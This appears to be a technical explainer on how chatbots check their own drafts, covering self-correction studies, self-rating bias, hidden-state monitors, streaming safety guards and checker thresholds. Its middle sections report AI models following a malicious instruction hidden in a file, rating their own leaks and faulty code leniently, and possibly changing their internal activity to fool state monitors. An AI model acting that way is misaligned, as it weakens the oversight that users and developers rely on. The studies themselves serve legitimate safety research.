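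Tsui tested 14 open models without special training in reasoning. The tests contained 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with an error inserted into the solution, and 448 problems with real mistakes made by a language model. The average blind spot was 64.5 percent. On tests of logic and keeping track of objects, it was 62.8 percent. These percentages are relative losses, not the share of errors the models missed.

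Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average, which would lower a rate of 64.5 percent to about 7 percent. "But" and "However" helped less. The models could therefore correct many of these errors once prompted. But every item contained an error, so the result does not show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer. In a chatbot where 95 percent of drafts are sound, losing correct answers could matter more than catching errors.

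Inserted errors may also be easier to recognise than a model's own. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made on their own and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. The models probably could not have recognised some of the rest in any setting. The lower range is more useful to a builder than the 64.5 percent figure, because it suggests that changing who seems to have written a draft will expose only a small share of its real mistakes.

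### Attempts to explain the blind spot

Tsui attributes the blind spot to chatbots' training on polished answers, which seldom include a mistake followed by a correction. In five collections of ordinary training examples, the median example contained no correction words such as "Wait", "However" or "Hmm". In two collections written by reasoning models, the median example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

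To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections. Its blind spot shrank by 76 percent, even on mathematics, although over 98 percent of the examples were about other subjects. The model was still a poor checker. On the problems with genuine mistakes, its blind spot was only 21 percent, but it reached the right answer after 23.2 percent of its own errors and 29.5 percent of external ones.

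The difference between internal and external errors also appears in the hidden states. Tsui averaged this difference over many examples to get a direction, a list of numbers that represents the change from the user's turn to the model's. Subtracting this direction while a model processed its own errors made it correct more of them. A direction calculated from school mathematics also worked on the other tests, though Tsui tried it on only two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. "Wait" hardly moved the hidden states along this direction, so it must work in some other way.

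*The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, June 2026) gives a different account of what the models lack. The researchers put a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. In other versions, they also repeated the exact statement as a user's message, a calculator's output or a note in the system's memory. They counted a correction only if the model explicitly identified the statement as wrong.

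In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these external labels significantly increased corrections, by 23 to 93 percentage points. For example, Llama-3.3-70B flagged none of the false statements in its own mathematical reasoning but 86.7 percent of those repeated as memory. Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose from 53.3 to 93.3 percent.

Repeating a statement draws attention to it, so the team checked whether repetition alone could explain the gain. Repeating the statement within the model's own reasoning raised corrections by only 6.7 points. Qwen2.5-72B flagged 16.7 percent at first. Putting brackets or a neutral label around the repeated statement raised that figure to between 33 and 40 percent, and the memory label raised it to 70 percent. General warnings did not help, and the model flagged nothing after the warning "Intermediate arithmetic may be wrong".

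Chen and colleagues conclude that the models can verify a statement but have not learned to identify and reject part of their own reasoning. Their evidence is that the models often recalculated the right answer without mentioning the false statement. Relabelling therefore barely changed their final answers, though it greatly increased the number of errors they flagged. The increase still matters for a checker, whose job is to flag errors.

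The explanation remains incomplete. The team tested only 30 problems in each setting and already knew which statement was false, whereas a real checker has to find it. They also found no signal in the final layer of the model's hidden states that predicted when it would make a correction. The benefit of relabelling is also easy to undo. When instructed to treat its memory as true without verifying it, Qwen2.5-72B adopted the false statement in 70 percent of cases, up from 3.3 percent. A builder should therefore avoid presenting a draft to the checker as approved or trusted.

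Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical theory. They represent the way an error grows or fades as the model writes by a number ρ, and argue that the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ is at least 1. A word such as "Wait" should then trigger a correction if its effect on the hidden states, κ, satisfies

κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

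But when ρ is 1 or more, the right side is zero or negative, so any word with any effect should trigger a correction. The formula sets a positive threshold only when ρ is below 1, where the theory predicts no blind spot. It also cannot explain why "Wait" works better than "But". The proof also models external errors as text and internal ones as disturbances in the hidden states, but Tsui inserted both as text. The explanations based on training data and labels have much better support.

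### Whether newer models still have it

Reasoning models have little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests. Qwen3-32B, which can answer with or without reasoning first, recovered from 4.5 percent of internal errors without reasoning and 89.4 percent with it. Adding "Wait" raised the figure without reasoning to 79.3 percent. A chatbot that skips reasoning to answer faster may therefore still have the blind spot, even if the same model would avoid it with reasoning.

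Chen and colleagues found the same pattern. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, flagged every false statement in a small test, whatever its label. Tsui measured a blind spot of 52.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, both closed models. There is less evidence for other closed models because the test requires writing the beginning of the model's reply, which most developers do not allow.

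### Leniency towards one's own output

Tsui's experiment tested whether a model would correct itself without being asked, whereas a checker is explicitly asked for a verdict. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5, to rate the correctness of computer code and the risk of actions such as forwarding an email. In one version, the action appeared in a user's message in a fresh context. In the others, the model gave its rating in the same reply as the action or in its next turn.

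The models often rated an action more leniently in the conversation where they had taken it than in a fresh one. In one test, this made them five times as likely to approve code in which they had followed a malicious instruction hidden in a file. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 after leaking it.

The leniency was greater for bad work than for good, so it also made the ratings less informative. When GPT-5 rated its own code in a fresh context, a randomly chosen correct piece had a 99 percent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. The chance fell to 92 percent when GPT-5 rated the code in the turn after writing it, and to 89 percent when it rated the code in the same reply. A higher threshold cannot fully compensate, because some bad code then scores as high as good code.

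Telling a model in a fresh context that it had written the code changed its average rating by less than half a point out of ten. A builder therefore doesn't need to hide who wrote the draft, but should have it checked outside the conversation in which the model wrote it. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more time to reason did not consistently reduce its leniency, so this leniency can persist in models that have overcome Tsui's blind spot.

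This problem is also easy to miss in testing. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code formatted to look like its own, it told good code from bad just as well as it did in a fresh context. A builder who tested a self-check on other models' drafts would probably see no problem and could choose a threshold that fails in use. The test should use drafts that the model has just written.

In a fresh context, a model still tends to favour its own writing. Khullar and colleagues cite earlier findings that models favour text that is predictable to them, which includes their own text and that of closely related models. A fresh copy of the chatbot also has the same gaps in its knowledge. If the chatbot wrongly states that a medicine is safe with alcohol, a second copy will probably approve the claim. A model from another developer could make the same error but is less likely to.

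These experiments involved code and the use of software tools, so the size of the effect on conversation is uncertain. But Khullar and colleagues saw a similar bias when models judged how harmful essays were, a task closer to judging whether a reply is offensive.

### What a model can report about its own activity

There is also an argument for letting a model check itself. Suppose the shop's chatbot gives "eight" a probability of 51 percent and "six" 48 percent, and the software draws "eight". The draft would look the same if "eight" had a probability of 99 percent. An outside reader sees only the sentence, but the model's hidden states may reflect how close the decision was. If the model could use that information, it might catch mistakes that an outside reader could not.

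Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested a form of this access in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*. They borrowed the method from neurofeedback, in which people watch a measurement of their own brain activity and learn to change it. The team chose a direction in a model's hidden states and measured how strongly many sentences activated it. They then showed the model a series of sentences, each labelled 0 or 1 according to that measurement, and asked it to label a new one.

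The models' reports became more accurate as they saw more examples. They were most accurate for a direction that separated moral from immoral behaviour, and less accurate for directions with no clear meaning. The models could also partly control the activity when asked to write a sentence that would produce a given label. But their reports were much less accurate than is possible using the hidden states directly, and the team estimates that models can monitor only a small part of their internal activity.

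Models may achieve even these successes without examining their own hidden states. Those states depend on the text, so another reader with the same labelled sentences might notice that the ones marked 1 describe bad behaviour and label the next sentence correctly. The experiment shows that models can learn to predict their own activity from examples, but not that they have access to information an outsider lacks.

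*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, avoids asking models to describe themselves. In the Delegate Game, a model receives difficult questions and chooses whether to answer each one or hand it to a teammate. The model has the teammate's record so far, and the goal is to maximize the team's correct answers. If the model can detect its own uncertainty, it should hand over the questions it would get wrong.

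Ackerman compared these choices with the models' results on an earlier test of the same questions. A model might also pass on a question because it looks hard, so he statistically removed the influence of signs of difficulty such as topic and length. The remaining correlation was at most 0.3 (1 would be perfect) on each of four sets of questions. The models' knowledge of their own ability therefore explained at most 9 percent (0.3 squared) of the variation in their choices that those signs did not explain.

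For models whose token probabilities are available, uncertainty in the earlier test predicted the choices better, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model. But these probabilities were only moderately good at telling right answers from wrong ones, which partly explains the poor choices. Some models, GPT-5 most of all, also tended to answer regardless of the teammate's record. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose well enough for the team to beat its better member, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

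In the Second Chance Game, the model is given a question from the earlier test and told that its answer was wrong, but it isn't shown that answer. To give a different answer, it has to work out what it would have said. The best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Ackerman tested models from 2024 and 2025. The newer ones generally did better in both games, so models from late 2026 may have improved further.

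This evidence does not justify relying on a model's sense of its own mistakes. Doing so would also conflict with the remedy for leniency, which is to move the draft to a fresh context. A model has direct access to the computations behind its draft only while it continues the same conversation, where Khullar and colleagues found it most lenient. In a fresh context the model is much less lenient, but it computes new hidden states from the text and loses whatever the old ones contained.

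### Reading the hidden states from outside

A separate reader of hidden states avoids this conflict because it uses the writing model's activity without relying on the model's judgement. The Word Salad Chopper, for example, detects loops from the hidden state at each blank line. Such a reader detects only the flaw it was trained on, so a builder needs a separate one for each kind of flaw.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has an interpretability team that studies what happens inside a model. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey reports that the team now focuses more on research likely to help safety work within 18 months. One aim is to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect hidden states directly.

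The team has a practical reason to develop them. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less text to check. However, the team is mainly looking for misconduct that a model does not mention, such as an attempt to cover up a forbidden action. A shop's chatbot that gives the wrong closing time may have no hidden intention to find, and a text comparison would detect the contradiction more directly.

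Hidden-state readers can also fail without warning. A classifier trained on tactless replies about bereavement may learn to recognise the subject of death rather than tactlessness, just as HaloGuard's first version learned to recognise dangerous requests. And if models can partly control their own internal activity, as Ji-An and colleagues found, training a chatbot to score well on such a reader could teach it to change its hidden states without changing the reply. Builders who use a reader as a check should therefore be wary of also training the chatbot on its score.

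### The case for independent review

The findings on leniency support a more general proposal that an independent reviewer should check every important reply or action before it takes effect. The reviewer could be another model or a fresh copy of the same one, working from written rules. A model that has just reasoned its way to a conclusion still has those arguments in its context, and asking whether it is sure encourages it to repeat them. A persistent user may also have swayed it over many turns. A reviewer that hasn't been through the same reasoning and conversation is more likely to notice mistakes.

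Such a review can be practical if its depth depends on the stakes. A reply about opening hours might need only a quick check, while a reply about medication could justify review by a second model and, if the two models disagree, by a person. The reviewer judges the reply itself, so it can still be useful when the writing model's stated reasoning is misleading.

But the reviewer needs the right context. A reviewer that sees only "Enjoy having the place to yourself!" cannot tell that the reply is insensitive to a user whose husband has just moved into a care home. A sensible compromise is to give the reviewer the conversation and the draft but leave out the writer's private reasoning, which may contain the arguments that misled the writer.

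A related proposal is to train models in metacognitive skills, such as stopping at the right moment, choosing what to verify, and deciding between conflicting answers. People do much of this from habit and rarely write it down, so models have few examples to learn from. Tsui's experiment gives the proposal some support, since training on 5,306 examples of reasoning made one model correct itself more often. But besides learning to write "Wait", a model has to judge whether its second answer is better than its first.

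The main objection is that making the reviewer independent does not remove what it and the writer both learned in training. Developers train chatbots partly on people's preferences, and people often prefer replies that agree with them. Suppose a user writes that he will skip his sister's wedding because she once forgot his birthday, and the draft congratulates him on setting boundaries. A reviewer with the same training may approve the draft as warm and supportive. Better reasoning may not help if training has rewarded the model for working out what the user wants to hear.

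This objection is weaker for flaws that a checker can verify. People's preferences don't affect whether a draft gives a different closing time from an earlier reply, and developers can reward a model for judging this correctly. Rewards for tact usually come from the same kind of preferences that caused the problem. A builder can reduce the risk by asking the reviewer a narrow question, such as whether the draft endorses a harmful decision merely because the user wants approval. To find out whether this works, the builder has to compare the reviewer's verdicts with those of people who weren't part of the conversation.

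### Which checker suits which flaw

For contradictions, the best choice is usually a strong language model in a fresh context. The builder should give it the conversation and the draft as a transcript, and ask it to quote the earlier statement that the draft contradicts. Quoting gives the model a specific statement to name and reject, which Chen and colleagues found was missing when models audited their own reasoning. The same model can write and check the reply, because finding a contradiction in the text takes no special knowledge. A different model is better for deciding which of the two statements is true.

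Counting repeated sequences and comparing embeddings catch much repetition with little compute, so a language model is seldom needed to detect it. A hidden-state reader is worth adding for a reasoning model that writes at length, if the builder runs the model and can train the reader on its loops. The model itself is a poor choice for stopping a loop. The Gemma model, for example, wrote "I am looping" and kept looping. A separate language model is useful mainly for deciding whether the user wanted the repetition.

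A separate classifier or guard model works well for offensive wording, because it can check every draft with little compute and the builder can measure its errors on labelled examples. Insensitivity is harder to detect because it depends on the user's situation. A language model in a fresh context, preferably from a different developer, should check for it, using the relevant conversation and a written policy with examples. Until the builder has enough labelled drafts to measure this model's recall and false alarm rate, its approval is weak evidence that a reply is tactful, especially when the reply tells the user what they hoped to hear.

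## Choosing when to check: the whole draft, each sentence or each token

A system can check a draft once, when it is complete, or repeatedly while the model is still writing. Suppose a model writes 40 tokens a second and the reply is 160 tokens long. If the system waits for the whole draft, the user sees nothing for four seconds, plus the time the check takes. If it checks each sentence, and sentences are about ten tokens long, the first sentence can appear after a quarter of a second plus one check. If it checks every token, the first word appears almost immediately.

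A check that runs earlier has less text to judge. Suppose a shop's chatbot has said that the shop closes at six on weekdays, and its next draft begins "We're open until eight". This probably contradicts the earlier reply if the sentence ends there, but not if it continues "on Saturdays". A checker that has to decide right after "eight" can't distinguish the two cases.

### Two errors that streaming adds

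A checker that reads an unfinished reply can stop it too early, when the full reply would have been sound, or too late, after the user has seen the flaw. Recall is the same for late and timely stops, because the checker flags the reply in both cases. Deleting the text from the screen helps little if the user has already read it.

Premature stops become more likely as the number of checks grows, because a single flag can end the reply. If each token of a sound 160-token reply had a 0.1 percent chance of causing a flag, independently of the others, the system would stop 15 percent of such replies. The real increase is smaller because scores at neighbouring tokens tend to be similar. Some guards also require two flags in a row before stopping a reply. In an intermediate version of HaloGuard 2.0, Lenin and colleagues found that 37.4 percent of false alarms came within the first three tokens,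 before the reply had any real content.

Even exact word matching can stop a reply too early. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) describes a filter that blocks replies containing certain pairs of words, such as "color" and "shape". In one example, the text arrives in four pieces: "color", "s", "color" and "shape". The filter finds "color" in the first piece, but the second turns it into "colors", which doesn't count. The third supplies "color" as a separate word, and the fourth completes the pair, so the filter withholds the fourth piece. The next letter might have been another "s", which would have made the word "shapes" and broken the match, but the filter can only check the text it has received.

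Frost's filter avoids late stops by checking each piece before releasing it. It also stores partial matches, so it doesn't reread the whole reply every time. For a text of 16,384 characters in pieces of 64, the filter took 30 milliseconds in total, compared with 97 for rereading. With pieces of 512 characters, there was much less rereading to do, and rereading was faster, at 12 milliseconds compared with 29 for the filter.

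A higher threshold reduces premature stops but makes the checker slower to flag real harm. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) reports how long several guards took to flag 813 unsafe replies. When the threshold allowed false alarms on 5 percent of sound replies, the guard Qwen3Guard-Stream had a median delay of 7 tokens. At 1 percent, its delay rose to 17 tokens, which is enough for a whole sentence. The paper's own guard, ToRA, went from 5 tokens to about 8.

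### DIRECTOR, one method for three flaws

In 2022, a team at Meta tried to prevent toxic replies, contradictions and repetition with a single method that acts at every token. Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, started from an ordinary language model, which ends in a component called a head. The head converts the hidden state into a probability for each possible next token. DIRECTOR has a second head, a classifier, which estimates how likely the text is to be acceptable if the model adds a given token. The software combines the two:

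P(x) = P_LM(x) × P_class(x)^γ / Z

P_LM(x) is the usual probability of token x, and P_class(x) is the classifier's estimate for it. The weight γ sets how much the classifier counts, and at γ = 0 it has no effect. Z is the sum of the products for all tokens, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the chatbot has said that the shop closes at six every day and has now written "We're open until". With made-up numbers for three possible next tokens, the calculation gives:

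| Next token | Language model | Classifier | Combined, γ = 1 | Combined, γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eight | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.001 |
| six | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.967 |
| late | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.032 |

At γ = 1 the products are 0.10, 0.36 and 0.06, which add up to 0.52, so the model would still write the contradictory "eight" with a probability of 0.10/0.52, or 0.19. At γ = 5 it would almost never do so. Arora and colleagues used a weight of 5 for safety, 1 for contradiction and 0.8 for repetition.

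DIRECTOR makes a bad token unlikely before the model writes it, instead of flagging drafts. There is usually nothing to discard, but DIRECTOR cannot go back if a bad token gets through.

The classifier head learned about safety from comments labelled toxic or harmless, and about contradiction from the labelled DECODE dialogues. In both cases, every token took the label of its whole utterance, so even the "I" that opens an insult counted as a bad token. For repetition, the team generated text with the language model GPT-2, and a program labelled each token by whether it belonged to a repeated sequence.

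### What DIRECTOR achieved

In the safety test, the models answered toxic comments from Wikipedia. The original model, a BlenderBot with 400 million parameters, often replied with toxic comments too because it had learned from Reddit. A separate classifier judged 60.7 percent of its replies safe, compared with 90.3 percent of DIRECTOR's. On prompts from DECODE, DIRECTOR raised the share of replies judged free of contradiction from 77.0 to 92.1 percent. In ordinary conversation, its replies overlapped with human ones about as much as the original model's did.

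The team compared DIRECTOR with three methods that use a second network of 300 million parameters. Reranking scores only the finished candidates. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) applies the classifier at every token. The classifier reads the text so far plus one candidate token and predicts whether the finished text will have the desired property. This lets the method choose words that leave room for later ones. In one test, the model had to complete a ten-syllable line of verse that rhymed with "fear". After seven syllables it wrote "pretty", which left room for "clear" as the tenth.

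FUDGE is slow because the classifier must assess each candidate token separately. In *Am I Me or You?*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2021) reduce this work with PACER, which scores candidates at only a small share of positions, such as 5 percent, and then reranks the complete replies. They developed it for chatbots in a fantasy game that confused their own character with the user's, and it cut these mistakes from 6.45 to 4.27 percent of replies.

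| Method | Judged safe (%) | Seconds per reply | Judged consistent (%) | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.7 | 0.228 | 77.0 | 0.195 |
| Reranking | 74.6 | 0.247 | 87.0 | 0.203 |
| FUDGE | 62.8 | 1.988 | 88.0 | 7.347 |
| PACER | 73.1 | 3.726 | 91.5 | 7.561 |
| DIRECTOR | 90.3 | 0.316 | 92.1 | 0.190 |

FUDGE and PACER took roughly 9 to 39 times as long as the original model. DIRECTOR ran at close to the original model's speed because its second head uses hidden states the model has already computed and scores every possible next token in one step. But the builder has to retrain the model. When the team trained only the second head and left the original model unchanged, the safety score was 77.5 percent, little better than reranking.

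The classifiers that graded these replies were trained on the same datasets as DIRECTOR, so they may have missed the same flaws. In DECODE's reranking test, a detector's count of contradictions fell far more than the number people found. When Arora and colleagues had people judge 150 replies for safety, the judges rated 107 of DIRECTOR's safe, against 54 of the original model's. The improvement was therefore real, but people accepted only 71 percent of DIRECTOR's replies, compared with the classifier's 90 percent. People did not check the replies for contradictions. A reply can also avoid contradiction without answering the question. Asked when it had last made an omelette for breakfast, DIRECTOR replied, "Yes, it was delicious!"

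The team measured repetition with a score based on repeated sequences of one to five tokens, weighted towards longer ones. It fell from 74.75 for GPT-2 to 20.50 for the best version of DIRECTOR. Some of the improvement came from shorter replies, which averaged 30 tokens instead of 51. When the team made a similar version write 52 tokens every time, the score was 35.95. A simple rule that forbids any three-token sequence from appearing twice scored 20.99, almost as good as the best version. But in the team's examples, text written under that rule still tended to repeat itself in slightly different words, and DIRECTOR's text did so less.

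Arora and colleagues trained a separate model for each flaw and left the combination to future work. DIRECTOR therefore showed that the same method can reduce each of the three flaws, but it did not test whether one model can avoid all three at once. A combined model would have to use a single weight, for example, and the best weight for safety was six times the best weight for repetition.

Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), from the same group, got better scores without a second head. In *The Cringe Loss*, they trained the model directly on examples of bad replies. For each token in a bad reply, they picked another token that the model considered likely and trained the model to prefer it. They then had a classifier label the model's new replies and trained it again on those. The model scored 99.9 percent for safety and 96.5 percent for consistency, compared with 95.2 and 94.7 percent for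 their own version of DIRECTOR. The safety score is inflated because the same classifier labelled the training replies and graded the results, though a different safety test also favoured the method. This training adds no delay when the chatbot replies, but it does not stop the bad replies that the model still produces from being sent.

### SentGuard and the hidden sentence

Newer systems mostly leave the chatbot unchanged and run a separate guard model on its output. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard with 4 billion parameters that checks one sentence at a time. The system holds back the first sentence while the guard checks it and the chatbot writes the second. If the guard approves the first sentence, the system shows it and sends the second to the guard. The user stays about one sentence behind the chatbot and never sees a flagged sentence.

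Checking each segment while the chatbot writes the next one removes most of the delay. In the team's simulation, an average reply had 16 segments of about ten tokens, and each check took 36 milliseconds. If the chatbot paused for every check, the reply would take 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds longer. At 160 tokens a second, however, the chatbot takes 62.5 milliseconds to write the next segment, so the guard finishes first and only the final check adds a delay, of 36 milliseconds. A single check of the finished reply would add the same delay. At 320 tokens a second, the guard falls slightly behind at each segment, and the delay grows to 102.5 milliseconds. These figures are for the delay at the end of the reply and exclude the wait for the first segment, which is about a quarter of a second at 40 tokens a second.

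Checking segment by segment works much better with a fast checker than a slow one. Suppose a large language model takes a second to check each segment for contradictions. If it checks 16 segments one after another, the last segment appears after more than 16 seconds. If it checks the whole draft once, a chatbot writing 40 tokens a second can show everything after five seconds. A builder with a slow checker should therefore check longer passages or run several checks at once.

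Across five tests of harmful content, SentGuard caught 90.5 percent of unsafe replies within their first two sentences. It wrongly flagged 7.41 percent of safe replies at some point. This false-alarm rate ranged from about 4.5 to 15.2 percent across the tests, so a builder would need to measure it on the chatbot's own replies.

Guards designed for complete replies did much worse on fragments. On the team's own test, Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen had an F1 of 95.3 when it read complete replies, but when it read the same kind of replies sentence by sentence, it flagged 45.4 percent of the safe ones at some point. SentGuard's average implies that it wrongly flagged about 5 percent of safe replies on this test, though it had trained on data built in the same way. On a different test, GPT-5.5, a strong general model, wrongly flagged 24.6 percent of safe replies, compared with 7.9 percent for SentGuard.

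Training a checker on unfinished text can make it much better at judging unfinished replies. Yu and colleagues trained SentGuard on 62,000 complete and partial conversations, with many of the partial ones cut close to the first unsafe sentence. On one test, it caught 83.5 percent of unsafe replies in the first sentence, compared with 53.9 percent when trained only on complete replies. Shuster and colleagues found a smaller effect in 2021, when they trained classifiers to recognise which of 427 characters was speaking. On partial utterances, a classifier trained on partial text was right 80.5 percent of the time, compared with 75.3 percent for one trained on complete text. On complete utterances, the classifier trained on complete text did slightly better.

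Training data should also show where the flaw begins, but most datasets label only the whole reply. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gradually estimates where the harm starts during training. In ToRA's small pilot, a guard trained without this information caught about as many unsafe replies as one trained with it, but its median delay was 25 tokens instead of 5.

### StreamGuard and forecasting harm

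SentGuard flags a reply when the text so far appears unsafe, while StreamGuard predicts whether the reply is likely to become harmful. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a draft that begins "To build a bomb, first you must". This opening contains no instructions yet, but most ways of finishing it would be harmful.

To train the guard, the team took the beginning of a reply and had four language models each write four continuations. Another guard, Qwen3Guard, scored each completed reply from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). The training target was the average of these scores:

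v = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₆) / 16

If 12 of the 16 continuations scored 1 and the others 0, the target would be 0.75. A beginning such as "The" gets a low target even if the reply it came from turned out harmful, because most replies that begin with "The" are harmless. This avoids the problem with DIRECTOR, which labelled every word of a bad reply as bad.

But a guard that forecasts harm will stop some safe replies, even if it estimates the probability of harm perfectly. If a draft has a 75 percent chance of becoming harmful and the guard flags anything above 50 percent, one in four of the replies it stops at that point would have been safe.

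The largest version, with 8 billion parameters, flagged 92.6 percent of the 813 unsafe replies that the ToRA team also used on time and 2.5 percent late, and missed 4.9 percent. It also wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of a set of safe replies that resemble unsafe ones. A similar-sized Qwen3Guard-Stream missed 7.9 percent of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 4.6 percent of the safe ones.

"On time" is a generous standard. It means the guard flagged the reply before the end of the first unsafe sentence, so a user could have read most of that sentence before the flag. In 91 percent of the replies, the first unsafe sentence was also the first sentence of the reply, so the test shows little about whether the guard detects harm that begins later. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a harder test, which places long harmless introductions before some of the unsafe passages and measures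 whether a guard avoids flagging the reply until the harm begins.

StreamGuard takes 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, depending on its size. On the same hardware, a chatbot with 8 billion parameters took 9.8 milliseconds to write a token, and one with 70 billion took 99. On average, even the slowest version of StreamGuard finishes before the next token is ready. But if the system shows tokens without waiting for the guard, the token that triggers the flag is already on screen.

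The team also tried replacing the average of the 16 scores with the highest or the lowest:

| Training target | On time (%) | Late (%) | Missed (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 95.1 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| Average score | 92.6 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Lowest score | 82.5 | 9.0 | 8.6 | 4.1 |

With the highest score among the continuations, a beginning counts as dangerous if even one continuation is harmful, so the guard stops replies sooner but raises 50% more false alarms. With the lowest score, a beginning counts as dangerous only if every continuation is harmful, and late stops become more than three times as common.

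### A second look before stopping

A builder can reduce premature stops by running a second check when the first one flags a reply. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that stopped at the word "overdose" in "how to overdose", even when the text was about preventing one. In the paper's system, the second check is a version of the same guard trained to reason. It predicts roughly how the reply will continue and uses that prediction to judge the reply. The system stops the reply only if both checks find it unsafe.

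The team tested this on GPT-4o's replies to harmless requests that sound dangerous. The original guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, wrongly stopped 28.4 percent of them, while the complete system stopped 7.2 percent. Without the second check, the rate rose back to 28.7 percent. Adding the second check only slightly increased the share of successful attempts to trick GPT-4o into harmful replies, from 12.0 to 12.5 percent. These rates would probably be lower in everyday conversation, since the tests consist of difficult cases.

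The chatbot keeps writing during the second check, so the builder must either hold back the new text or risk stopping the reply too late. Holding text back delays only the few replies that are flagged. *PGuard* (2026) describes a similar setup, in which a fast guard reads everything and passes only flagged text to a slower guard that reasons. PGuard can also score only some of the tokens, because harm usually appears in phrases rather than single tokens.

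### Which flaws show early

Yang and Klein call a rule "prefix-checkable" if a system can enforce it by never choosing a word that breaks it. Bans on certain words and on repeating any three-token sequence are prefix-checkable. A rule about topic or formality is not, because no single word shows whether the text follows it.

Loops are the easiest of the flaws to catch early, because each new copy adds evidence and counting copies takes little enough computation to do at every token. DIRECTOR's classifier head also gave repeated tokens low scores as they appeared. The system still has to wait for several copies, because one repeated sentence may be deliberate. At 40 tokens a second, Chen and Wang's rule would take almost four seconds to detect a loop of a 30-token sentence.

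A checker can often spot offensive wording from a single word, but the rest of the sentence may show that the chatbot is quoting or rejecting it. Checking whole sentences instead of single tokens avoids some of these false alarms.

A checker usually has to read at least to the end of a sentence to detect a contradiction. In "We're open until eight on Saturdays", for example, the day comes last. Sometimes the checker needs the next sentence too. If the chatbot writes "We close at eight. I told you six earlier, but that was wrong", a system that checks each sentence separately may stop the reply before the correction.

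Insensitivity can take the longest to detect because the problem may be something missing. For example, if a user asks how to close her late husband's bank account, the chatbot might give accurate instructions but no sympathy. No single sentence is wrong, and a check can't confirm that sympathy is missing until the reply ends. But it can catch a tactless remark as soon as the sentence is complete.

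The streaming guards described above look for harmful content, so their results don't show how well the same methods would catch contradictions or tactlessness. Until someone measures that, the safest arrangement is to count repetitions at every token, run a fast guard on each sentence before showing it, and check for contradictions and tactlessness once the draft is complete. For most short replies, this adds a few seconds' wait. For a long reply, the system can release each paragraph after checking it together with everything before it, though it may stop a reply that the next paragraph would have corrected.

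## Acting on a flag and measuring whether the check helps

Suppose 5 percent of a chatbot's drafts are flawed, and its checker has a recall of 75 percent and a false alarm rate of 10 percent. Out of 1,000 drafts, the checker flags about 38 of the 50 flawed ones and 95 of the 950 sound ones. Only 28 percent of these roughly 133 flags are correct, so any action the system takes on all flagged drafts affects about five sound drafts for every two flawed ones.

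Precision depends on the chatbot as well as the checker. The odds that a flagged draft is flawed are the odds before the check, multiplied by recall divided by the false alarm rate:

(0.05 / 0.95) × (0.75 / 0.10) = 0.39

Odds of 0.39 to 1 equal a probability of 28 percent. If developers improved the chatbot until only 1 percent of its drafts were flawed, the same checker's precision would fall to 7 percent. *HALLMARK* (2026) reports this effect in tools that look for invented citations. When about 2 percent of citations are invented, one in every 6 to 10 flags from the best tools is correct. For the tools that flag most readily, fewer than one in 35 flags is correct, even though these tools catch at least 87 percent of the invented citations.

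### Setting the threshold by cost

Whether 28 percent is good enough depends on what each mistake costs. Let M be the cost of sending a flawed reply and F the cost of interfering with a sound one. If a draft has a probability q of being flawed, sending it costs q × M on average, and flagging it costs (1 − q) × F. Flagging is cheaper when

q > F / (F + M)

If a flawed reply does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the system should flag every draft with more than a 10 percent chance of being flawed. This assumes the system always repairs the flawed drafts it flags. If repairs work only half the time, flagging a flawed draft prevents only half the harm on average, and the threshold rises to 1 / (1 + 4.5), or about 18 percent.

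Many checkers produce scores that are not true probabilities. In that case, a builder can try several thresholds on labelled drafts and add up the penalties for errors at each one. The table shows this for 1,000 drafts, with a penalty of 1 for each flawed reply sent. The higher threshold has a made-up recall of 50 percent and a false alarm rate of 2 percent.

| | Flawed replies sent | False alarms | Total cost if a false alarm costs 0.02 | Total cost if it costs 0.5 |
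|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Lower threshold | 12.5 | 95 | 14.4 | 60 |
| Higher threshold | 25 | 19 | 25.4 | 34.5 |

A penalty of 0.02 might represent a one-second wait while the chatbot writes another draft, and a penalty of 0.5 might represent the loss of a useful answer. The lower threshold is best when the penalty is 0.02, but when it is 0.5, that threshold is worse than having no check.

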